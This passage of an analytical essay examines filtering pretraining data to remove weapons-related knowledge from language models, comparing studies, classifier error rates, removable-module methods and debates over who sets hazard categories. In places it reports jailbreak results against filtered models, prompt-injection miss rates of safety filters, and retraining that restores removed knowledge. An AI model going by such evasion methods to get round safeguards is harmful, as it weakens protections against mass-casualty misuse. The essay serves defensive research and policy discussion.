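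To test the idea, they used two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini's group had trained, one on ordinary text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They sent both models 250 harmful requests, using several kinds of jailbreak. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal and how correct and specific it was. The filtered model resisted some attacks slightly better but was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. The two models scored about the same on general tests.

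The researchers count this as evidence for their hypothesis, and it does support the part about propensities, but it has little bearing on the part about knowledge. Although the grader considered correctness, the requests covered harmful behaviour in general, and the researchers did not report how the two models did on questions about biological weapons. They also caution that findings from such small models may not apply to large ones.

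The claim about propensities needs some qualification. In Li's experiment, the model trained on clean text was less toxic until somebody treated it, so filtering did change a propensity, but less usefully than later training could. Developers can also shift propensities during pretraining by adding text, as Maini's group did with refusals and moral lessons, and this may be a better way to get a well-behaved model than removing bad examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that inserting synthetic documents into an ordinary training mix improved the model's starting tendencies with little loss of general ability, and did not obviously require special filtering of the rest.

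The half about knowledge has more support. O'Brien's group cites a study by Lee and colleagues that reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million parameters. Anthropic's filtering experiment and the work on token-level filtering also lowered performance on the targeted subjects while leaving most other abilities alone. But a filter that removes one document in twelve can show only that the dangerous knowledge was somewhere in that twelfth, so it can't confirm the hypothesis that such knowledge comes from "a small subset of training documents".

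The hypothesis also divides abilities too neatly into isolated facts and attitudes. Some of the most worrying abilities are skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, which a model may learn from ordinary code. Planning a long series of experiments takes judgement as well as facts. O'Brien's group tested facts with short questions, so their results do not show whether filtering would work on skills like these.

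### The missing comparison

The main studies of text filtering differ in almost everything that could affect their results.

| | Maini and colleagues | Li and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the text | Keep only pages scored safe | Add 4chan posts | Remove biology related to weapons |
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | About 1 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Later training | Chat, refusals, then mathematics | Several methods compared | None in the basic comparison |
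| What they tested | Willingness to comply | Toxic language | Answers to biology questions |

None of these studies tests a moderation filter and a hazard filter on the same questions about dangerous knowledge. Maini's group filtered by moderation categories and measured behaviour, while O'Brien's group filtered by a hazard category and measured knowledge. The difference between their results could therefore come from the filters, the tests or the models. O'Brien's group had a test of hazardous knowledge and borrowed Maini's moderation-filtered models, but used those models to study jailbreaks.

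For a fair comparison, researchers would train three models of the same design on the same number of tokens from one large collection of text. They would leave the text unfiltered for the first model, filter it by a moderation standard for the second, and filter it for hazardous biology for the third. They would then give every model both kinds of test. A fourth model, trained with an equal amount of harmless biology removed instead, would help show whether the hazard filter works simply by making a model bad at biology in general.

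If O'Brien's hypothesis is right, the model trained on moderated text should score nearly as high on hazardous biology as the unfiltered one. Moderation might lower its score slightly by accident, since Maini's scale penalises medical advice and the classifiers wrongly flagged many safe pages. If it scored as low as the model trained without hazardous biology, much of the case against moderation categories would fail. That seems unlikely because few scientific papers contain slurs or threats, but this prediction is based on what the filters target, and these studies did not test it.

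The models would have to be good enough at biology for filtering to cause a measurable drop in their performance. With models like Maini's, which score barely above chance on general knowledge, every filter would appear to make no difference. The comparison would therefore cost more than most university groups can easily afford, although a large AI developer would spend far more on training a single product.

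### Agent lists and protein models

A developer who accepts the case for a hazard filter could most easily build one that removes whatever relates to the agents on an official control list. An experiment on proteins gives some idea of how that might work. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues trained models on the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, which biologists write as strings of letters. The models learn by guessing letters that the researchers have hidden.

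They sorted the viral proteins in a public database into nested tiers, so that each tier contains all the narrower ones below it.

| Tier | Contents | Sequences removed | Share of database (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proteins of all viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77 |
| 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | 130,503 | 0.26 |
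| 3 | Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11 |
| 4 | "Pathogens of concern" | No model trained | – |
| 5 | Influenza A | No model trained | – |

Tier 4 is essentially a list of agents, consisting of human-infecting viruses on the Australia Group's export-control list or the American lists of select agents. The researchers used the two narrowest tiers only to test models they had trained without one of the wider tiers.

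Filtering damaged the models' performance on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The damage was greater in larger models. One test asked the models to rank mutations by their effects, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. From the smallest models, with 8 million parameters, to the largest, with 3 billion, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. Up to this size, larger models mostly did not fill in the gaps by reasoning from related proteins. Further training can restore the lost performance.

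In the letter-guessing test, most of the performance loss was on viruses that infect humans but are not on the control lists. For the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total loss among the families with enough test sequences to compare. Maiwald and colleagues attribute this partly to the unfiltered models being better at retroviruses than at the other families, so filtering could reduce their performance on retroviruses more.

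A test of dangerous knowledge should report results for each family of agents, because an attacker needs only one and the average alone can mislead. A model's overall score on viruses could fall sharply because it had lost knowledge of retroviruses, even if it retained knowledge of the agents that officials fear most.

Removing only the agents on the control lists would probably leave a model's ability with unlisted human viruses largely intact. This is a guess, because the researchers did not train such a model, but in their models with 650 million parameters, removing only the viruses that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, mainly damaged performance on the families removed and had little effect on other viral families. That gap would be acceptable if the lists included every virus that could serve as the basis of a weapon. The American research policy of 2026 stopped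 relying on lists because its drafters thought the lists were incomplete.

Removing everything viral, the other extreme, has surprisingly little extra effect. At 650 million parameters, the filter for human-infecting viruses removed about one sequence in nine hundred. The widest filter removed 42 times as many, but the average loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. O'Brien suggests that exact knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and this result fits that suggestion much better than O'Brien's own filter does. The result also suggests that a category such as "viruses that infect humans" may be more useful than either a short list of feared agents or the whole of virology.

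The researchers trained only one model of each kind, using a design that is relatively poor at viral proteins. They measured how well the models predicted biological facts, not how much the models would help somebody cause harm. Text is also harder to filter by category than proteins are. Nearly every viral sequence in the database has a label that identifies the virus, so a computer can apply the category almost without error, but web pages have no such labels.

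## How precisely can a written category be turned into a filter?

After choosing a category, a developer needs a classifier to apply it to web pages. Researchers usually check a classifier on test documents before running it over a whole collection. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this for CBRN weapons, the classifier with the best test score did not help when used in the filter.

### Anthropic's experiment

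The researchers tried five kinds of classifier:

- a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read a written description of harmful CBRN content (a "constitution") and flagged documents that matched it;
- a much smaller language model, which they fine-tuned on examples labelled harmful or harmless;
- a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN text, which they compared with an ordinary model, since a document that the canary finds much easier to predict is probably more of the same;
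- a very cheap program that learned from labelled examples which words and pairs of words to look for;
- a program that measured how densely a document mentioned names from a sensitive list.

To compare them, the researchers needed documents they knew to be harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of the model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

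Most of the classifiers were scored by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

The researchers scanned the collection with the small model, which took much less compute to run. Using the list of names to flag more documents brought no consistent improvement. They also combined the small model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-step filter. The model trained on the text that passed this filter scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered text, although the filter was meant to lower that score.

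Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web pages may differ so much from the synthetic documents that scores on one poorly predict scores on the other. Or the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into written instructions, so that a model learns it better from labelled examples. They tested neither explanation, and the increase was small enough that it may have been partly due to chance.

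Other work gives some support to both explanations. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the American nuclear weapons agency caught 94.8 percent of worrying prompts in a synthetic test, with no false positives, but later wrongly flagged real conversations about the news. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data has trouble capturing. In support of the second explanation, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that classifies text by reasoning from a written policy, and says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better. If the same is true of weapons knowledge, a carefully worded category won't be enough, and developers will need specialists to label many documents.

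The small model on its own did work as a filter. On the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered one 30.8. Their leads over guessing were therefore 8.7 and 5.8 points, and the relative fall was:

(8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 0.33, or 33 percent

The filter cut the model's lead over guessing by a third, though this was only 2.9 points, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points either way, so if both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the lead could have shrunk by as little as 25 percent or as much as 41 percent.

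The questions for this final test and those behind the synthetic harmful documents both came from WMDP, so both checks could have missed dangerous knowledge outside its topics. The researchers also read some of the documents the classifier had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. That is reassuring about precision, but reading flagged documents can't reveal the harmful ones the classifier missed.

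### The arithmetic of rare documents

A classifier can do very well on a test and still remove mostly harmless documents, because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and a classifier flags 90 percent of the hazardous documents and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 hazardous documents and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
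|---|---|---|
| Removed | 90 | 9,999 |
| Kept | 10 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the removed documents are hazardous. On a test with 100 documents of each kind, the same classifier would flag 90 hazardous documents and one harmless one, for an F1 of 0.94, which happens to be the score of Anthropic's small model. On the full collection its F1 would be about 0.02. The classifier is no worse than before, but harmless documents now outnumber hazardous ones by about ten thousand to one. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's filter may have been much more precise than this.)

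Losing 1 percent of a collection can matter because a classifier for weapons knowledge will make most of its mistakes on text about neighbouring subjects. If 20,000 of the million documents are about biology and nearly all the mistakes fall among them, the model loses about half of its biology. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive CBRN filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier with WMDP as a ready-made boundary. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier had a precision of 44 percent at a recall of 98 percent, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

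### Where to set the threshold

Whether so many false positives are acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a document is hazardous, *B* the cost of losing a harmless document, and *L* the cost of keeping a hazardous one. Removing the document is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*)*B*. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is hazardous, so the expected cost of keeping it is *pL*. The developer should remove the document when keeping it would cost more:

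*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *L* gives:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

If keeping a hazardous document is as bad as losing a harmless one, the filter should remove any document that is more than 50 percent likely to be hazardous. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 percent.

For insults, wrongly keeping a page and wrongly removing one may do roughly equal harm. One more rude page among millions will hardly change how a model talks, and losing one page of harmless slang won't matter much either. For a document that explains the hardest step in making a weapon, *L* could be enormous. A developer might therefore sensibly keep a page with a 30 percent chance of being abusive but remove one with a 2 percent chance of containing such an explanation.

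A filter with a single "harmfulness" score has to apply the same threshold to weapons information and rude text. A threshold of 50 percent keeps a weapons page that scores lower, while a threshold of 1 percent removes anything that might conceivably be rude. A developer who worries about both kinds of text needs a separate score for each, with its own threshold.

In the invented example, a flagged document has about a 0.9 percent chance of being hazardous. Under the formula, a developer who considers keeping a hazardous document 99 times as bad as removing a harmless one should leave the flagged documents in, because that chance is below the 1 percent threshold for removal. Removing them becomes the better choice only if the developer considers keeping a hazardous document more than about 111 times as bad.

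A classifier's score is seldom the actual probability that a document is hazardous. Chen and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.939. If those scores were probabilities, that threshold would imply that losing a harmless document is about fifteen times as bad as keeping a hazardous one, which is surely not Anthropic's view. To use the formula, a developer would have to check what share of real documents at each score are hazardous, which would mean reading a great many documents because so few are hazardous.

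*L* and *B* are even harder to estimate. *L* is small if a thousand other pages contain the same fact and large if the document is the only source. *B* grows as a filter removes more of a subject, because the last remaining good virology textbook is worth more to a model than one of fifty. Nobody has measured either, but using the formula at least requires a developer to state roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other.

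### Moderation models on weapons text

Chatbot companies already use classifiers to spot CBRN text, and the published error rates look good. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, the best content-moderation systems detected 93 to 96 percent of harmful material, though that figure covers all the harm categories together, not just CBRN. The *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports that xAI's input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests and none of the restricted chemistry requests. When the requests included a prompt injection, which is text planted to mislead an AI system, the filter missed 20 percent of the biology requests and 12 percent of the chemistry requests.

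A filter with a high detection rate can still be imprecise. In a collection like the invented one, even a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag far more harmless documents than there are hazardous ones. The test by Waibl and colleagues was also easier than filtering real documents, because they left out borderline requests. A language model wrote all the answers, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful ones were factually correct, because a moderation system's job is to recognise harmful intent and types of content. Correctness matters a great deal for training data, because a model can learn more that is useful to a weapon-maker from an accurate paper written without ill intent than from a malicious page with incorrect chemistry.

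*BioDisclose* (2026) comes closer to the distinction a data filter needs, because it grades biomedical answers on four levels by how much usable detail they disclose. People applied the levels very consistently, with an agreement score of 0.932, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An automated grader identified answers with detailed disclosure with a precision of 0.854 and a recall of 0.911. Its most serious mistakes were in distinguishing background from usable detail. A short answer containing a few key figures can disclose more than a long one full of advanced terms.

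The labels are less reliable for cyberattacks. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators sorted dual-use cyber risk into several bands. Any two of them chose the same band only 52.5 percent of the time, though they were within one band of each other 86.8 percent of the time. An annotator would often disagree with a classifier trained on another's ratings. If the threshold for removal fell between two bands, whether many documents were removed would depend on whose ratings were used.

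A bigger classifier may not solve this. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared five moderation models that differed in size by a factor of about a hundred. The stronger ones all detected physical harm and sexual content fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.63 and 0.78. On three other categories, every model scored between 0.29 and 0.42, and the paper attributes these low scores to the definitions of those categories. That is plausible, but the smaller models learned from labels supplied by a larger model, so they may have inherited its weaknesses.

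Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested moderation models on unsafe answers in Arabic, across many kinds of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 23.4 percent of them, Qwen3Guard 89 percent and PolyGuard 6.7 percent. A training collection contains many languages, along with scanned reports, code and tables, and a developer can't assume an error rate measured on chatbot requests applies to any of them.

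### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering smaller pieces of text can reduce how much harmless material is lost to false positives. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. Their models were too small to show much dangerous capability, even without filtering.

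Labelling tokens by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a language model's internal signals into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content, such as references to health. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the training text.

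The researchers tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. In the first, the model could read the tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the second, which worked better, a blank marker replaced them. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but no detectable ability in other subjects.

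The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier, at 0.941 against 0.894, but the two scores measure different tasks. This is another case in which the classifier with the better test score made the weaker filter. A document classifier can be right about every page and still leave a developer with a bad choice between keeping and removing whole pages that mix medical and other material.

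Token filtering is sensitive to wrong labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When the researchers randomly flipped more of its labels, the filter became much less effective, and the first few extra errors did the most damage. They found that a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of other text. A large enough model can then relearn most of the other material from what remains. This fits the formula for the threshold, but the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

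Token classifiers also learned well from poor labels. Those trained only on sentence or document labels marked tokens nearly as well as those trained on token labels. In another test, the researchers trained stronger classifiers on labels from weak ones. The stronger token classifier did better than the weak one it learned from, while the stronger document classifier did worse. Learning from poor labels could help with filtering weapons knowledge, for which good labels are scarce.

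Random errors are a fairly easy test, though, because a real classifier repeats the same mistake, for instance by passing every paper that describes a technique in plain words. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, whereas the aim is to remove whatever gives the model medical ability, and some influential tokens may contain no obvious medical knowledge. They also warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

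### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach leaves the hazardous documents in the training data and controls where in the model the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and trained it as follows:

1. When the model reads a document labelled as hazardous, only the reserved part learns from it.
2. When it reads a document labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to do without it.
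3. When it reads an unlabelled document, the whole model learns as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Under ordinary filtering, a model learns Spanish from every Spanish story the classifier misses, but with the reserved part, missed stories did very little harm. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent as many.

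The likely reason is that training on the labelled stories quickly makes the reserved part handle most of the model's Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish stories then mostly change that part too, so deleting it also removes what the model learned from them. The researchers measured which parameters each kind of story changed most, and the results fit this explanation. Leakage was also lower in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

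Spanish is easy to tell from English, so Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and another that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than either filter. It needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general knowledge. To restore the lost biology, an attacker had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for the stricter filter. When the biology was instead removed after training, 13 million tokens were enough to restore it.

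Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once by adding separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run therefore produced a model with sixteen possible combinations of modules. When all the data was accurately labelled, removing a module worked about as well as filtering. They then left half of the training data unlabelled and measured how well each model predicted text on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training, while the model with removable modules did only as well as one that had completed 60 percent.

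Much of a small model's skill in predicting a virology paper is general skill with language, which none of the methods was meant to remove, so the 60 percent figure doesn't mean that the model kept 60 percent of its virology. The researchers found that both filtering and removable modules became more effective as they increased the models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

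Removable modules also reduce the harm from a false positive. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless virology paper as hazardous, the public model probably loses most of what it learned from the paper, but a vetted laboratory can still use a version with the module switched on. *B* is therefore lower than with ordinary filtering, so the developer can set a lower threshold.

These methods help most with missing labels and are less likely to help when the category itself is wrong, because a module can absorb unlabelled documents only if they resemble the labelled ones. If the written definition leaves out plain accounts of laboratory technique, the main part of the model will probably learn from them as usual. Roland and colleagues add that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, the two may be impossible to separate cleanly. They trained their cybersecurity module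 on research papers and tested its removal by measuring how well the model predicted more such papers. A model without that module might still be able to find flaws in software, since ordinary code stayed in its main training data.

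## Who disputes the categories, and who should set them?

Improving a classifier doesn't fix a badly chosen category, so it matters who chooses the categories and who can challenge them. Critics of moderation categories mostly disagree about values, such as how much offence people should have to tolerate, while critics of hazard categories mostly disagree about facts and tradeoffs, such as how much a paper or dataset would help an attacker and what medicine would lose without it. Experiments can settle some factual questions, such as whether a dataset makes a model better at predicting how viruses behave, but not questions of value, such as whether a joke is too cruel.

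### Disputes over values

Two people can agree on what a post means and still disagree about whether it is hateful. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) observe that societies differ over where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, and that anyone judging a case, including a scientist, will be influenced by their background.

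Researchers have found the same thing among the annotators whose labels train moderation classifiers. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was in African-American English. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when told the likely dialect, so missing context caused some of the bias. More context would not have removed all of it, since Sap and other colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that conservative annotators and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic but more likely to rate African-American English as toxic.

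Newer tools have had similar faults. In their 2026 review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues described the same bias against African-American English, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found that word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Annotation projects often settle disagreements by majority vote, as MLCommons did. This produces a usable label, but when two annotators call a post hateful, a third who speaks its dialect and considers it banter may well be right.

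Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that general lists of harms need adapting to the places where people use them. Their example is education, where American pupils have narrower free-speech rights than adults have outside school, and schools may watch pupils more closely than most adults would tolerate. The paper recommends that teachers, pupils and others in a school rework the general categories themselves, instead of receiving a finished list from an AI company.

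A company can follow this advice for a finished chatbot by giving schools a version with different rules. It can't easily do so when filtering pretraining data, because every customer gets a model trained on the same text. That is a good reason to handle contested judgements about offence after pretraining, where possible. Another reason is that companies change their minds, as Meta did in 2025 when it permitted insults it had previously removed.

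Hazard categories need less local adaptation because a nerve agent works the same way in every country, but they still involve value judgments. A country with frequent outbreaks of animal disease may want a model trained on a lot of virology, while a country that mainly fears terrorism may prefer one trained on less.

### Disputes over facts and costs

Experts disagree about how much AI already helps an attacker. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Steph Guerra, who led another RAND report, said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The two statements are compatible, since a model could give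 real guidance without giving most people enough to succeed. But they would lead a developer to quite different views of how urgently to filter training data.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes a wider disagreement. Some people expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation, while some biologists, including a few who have designed viruses, think the task is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do. Kaelber, who studies AI-assisted bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, rejects both views and argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways but cannot invent a wholly new one. Kaelber adds that nobody can make a virus without access to vital supplies.

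Kaelber's case rests partly on how often protein designs work. In 2022, the best methods for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target succeeded about once in a thousand attempts. By 2025, about half the designs worked. The number of designs a team must test to find one that works therefore fell from about a thousand to about two on average, which is few enough for a small team.

Hazard categories can become outdated because the knowledge an attacker lacks can change within a few years. A category written in 2022 might have focused on protein design. If AI tools now do much of that work, an explanation of how to produce and test the protein may help an attacker more than another paper on design.

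Kaelber also doubts that stronger safeguards on leading chatbots would hold back biological threats as well as they might hold back cyberattacks, because the most important tools for designing biological products are specialised models. That would make filtering a chatbot's training text less important. However, a chatbot that works as an agent can now operate specialised tools for its user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that the combination may have capabilities that separate tests of the agent and the tool would miss. A developer could therefore carefully filter the training data for both models and still misjudge what they can do together.

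The downsides of restriction are just as hard to estimate. Kaelber describes a biotechnology company that used AI to redesign the coat of a harmless virus so that it could carry DNA into the brain. The company hopes to treat diseases such as Huntington's. Somebody could use similar methods to change which organ a dangerous virus attacks, but a rule strict enough to prevent that might also delay the treatments. Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they do harm, and wants those cures counted in any decision about restraint.

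The RAND report led by Guerra proposes nine measures, including protection for some of the tools and datasets behind recent medical advances. Owens points out that limiting public access could slow science. To address this, Guerra would fund large new collections of medical data and give only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. Supporters of the Biosecurity Data Levels also want to keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Few people in this debate want to restrict all biological data. The disagreement is over how much to restrict and how hard it should be for scientists to get access.

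### Restrictions during an outbreak

Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, covers a scenario in which the Biosecurity Data Levels were already in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have belonged in the two most restricted levels.

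Bloomfield and colleagues would exempt significant outbreaks. The blog post argues that this exemption would be hardest to use when it was most needed. Before anyone knew how far an unfamiliar respiratory illness would spread, a panel that might not yet have met would have had to decide that the illness justified opening the data. The post therefore recommends exemptions that take effect quickly, without waiting for a committee.

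One way to provide this would be to reverse the default, so that data on any newly discovered human pathogen stay open for a fixed period unless a panel decides to close them. The drawback, as the blog post acknowledges, is that data on a new and dangerous virus are also what officials would most want to keep from an attacker. No rule removes that conflict, but a default at least settles in advance who bears the burden if the panel is slow to decide.

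The objection is weaker against filtering training text. A filter doesn't stop anyone from publishing a genome or reading a paper, and training data collected before an outbreak contains nothing about the new virus, filtered or not. A filtered model might lack useful background on related viruses, but users could supply some of it by putting the relevant papers in the prompt. A developer that used removable modules could also give public-health agencies a version that includes the virology module.

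### Does filtering equip censors?

Ball and Hackemann raise a different objection, that the methods developers use to make AI safe also work for censorship. Their main example for pretraining comes from China. Citing the Financial Times, they describe AI companies that filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords for material that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power. The technique closely resembles cleaning C4 with a list of rude words.

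Ball and Hackemann compare three ways of controlling a model: filtering its training data, training it further, and applying rules while it runs. Filtering is the hardest for a censor to use because it requires access to the whole training process and a great deal of computing power, but it also changes the model most deeply. Its effects can also spread to other companies. Western models have shown signs of censorship when users write in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that language. This can happen without the models' developers intending it.

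Filtering is also harder for users to notice than refusals. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre, the user learns that somebody has forbidden the subject, but if the model's training data left out the massacre, the user may see only an ordinary gap in its knowledge.

Narrow hazard categories answer part of this objection. Ball and Hackemann count an intervention as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. A filter confined to knowledge that helps people make mass-casualty weapons would probably not meet the first criterion, and independent checks could help it avoid meeting the second. Critics of such a filter can also ask which weapon a removed page would help someone make, whereas a category such as "harming the nation's image" has no comparable test. Chen and colleagues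 reduced a model's weapons knowledge without a significant loss on harmless tests, so a developer need not remove politics or history to reduce that knowledge.

Even if a category is narrow, a censor could use the same technique on other subjects. The method that Rathi and Radford used on medicine could be applied to the history of a protest movement. Ball and Hackemann warn of another risk, that a government could extend the meaning of "harmful content" on the pretext of national security. For example, the filter that O'Brien and colleagues built accidentally discarded some pandemic news. A government that wanted to hide how badly it had handled an outbreak could remove such news deliberately and justify the removal as biosecurity.

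Ball and Hackemann also consider the libertarian view that adults should be free to ask a model for what they like. Nobody expects Microsoft to check every document written in Word, even though some are radical pamphlets or dangerous instructions. The comparison works fairly well for pamphlets but badly for weapons, because a capable model might supply knowledge the user lacks, which Word does not do.

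They do not want safety research to stop. They recommend letting independent auditors see how developers train models, keeping a variety of competing models, teaching users about manipulation, and building standard tests for suppressed information. Such tests would be especially useful for filtering because outsiders could run them on a finished model without the developer's help.

### The secrecy problem

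A precise hazard category identifies the knowledge that matters most for a weapon, which makes it useful to a developer but would also make it useful to an attacker. Publishing which laboratory technique is the main obstacle, and which kinds of document explain it, would save a would-be weapon-maker a lot of searching. But if the categories are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are too broad, too narrow or politically motivated.

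Researchers who test models face the same choice. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test for AI agents, publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107. WMDP could publish its questions only because they test proxy knowledge. The indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier remain secret.

As a partial solution, a developer could publish a general description of the category, along with its error rates and the share of each subject it removed, and show the detailed indicators only to vetted auditors. The description could be as general as the National Academies' seven classes of experiment, which have been public since 2004 and don't teach readers how to do the experiments.

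Outsiders can check some of a secret filter's effects if the developer lets them test the finished model. To find out whether the filter removed too much, they can ask the model about ordinary virology, vaccine history or recent politics. Checking whether it removed too little is harder because they would need questions about the hazardous knowledge itself, and people who have such questions have good reason not to share them.

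### Who could set the categories?

The table roughly compares four candidates. The entries are judgements based on how such bodies usually work, and individual bodies will differ.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to secrets | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Strong on models, uneven on weapons | Little, unless a government shares | Mainly to owners and customers | Fast |
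| Government agencies | Strong on weapons, often weaker on the newest models | Best | To legislatures and courts, but secrecy weakens this | Often slow |
| Independent expert panel | Can combine both kinds | Only if some members have clearance | Depends on its founding rules | Slow without deadlines |
| Standards bodies | Strong on consistent wording and tests | Usually none | To members, and to the public if they consult it | Usually slow |

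Developers currently decide for themselves which data to exclude. In February 2026 Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the scientists behind the Biosecurity Data Levels, told Axios that there was "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". Developers were therefore making their best guess, and some had chosen to leave out viral data. A developer can revise its guess quickly, but it has an incentive to filter narrowly, because a broad filter may make its product worse at biology, which customers would notice, while the risk left by a narrow filter falls mostly on other people.

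Governments know more than AI developers about weapons but less about what the newest models can do. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), developers need the government to give them information about biological threats so they can build meaningful safeguards, and government departments need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. The delay in replacing the American policy on dangerous biological research showed that governments can also be slow.

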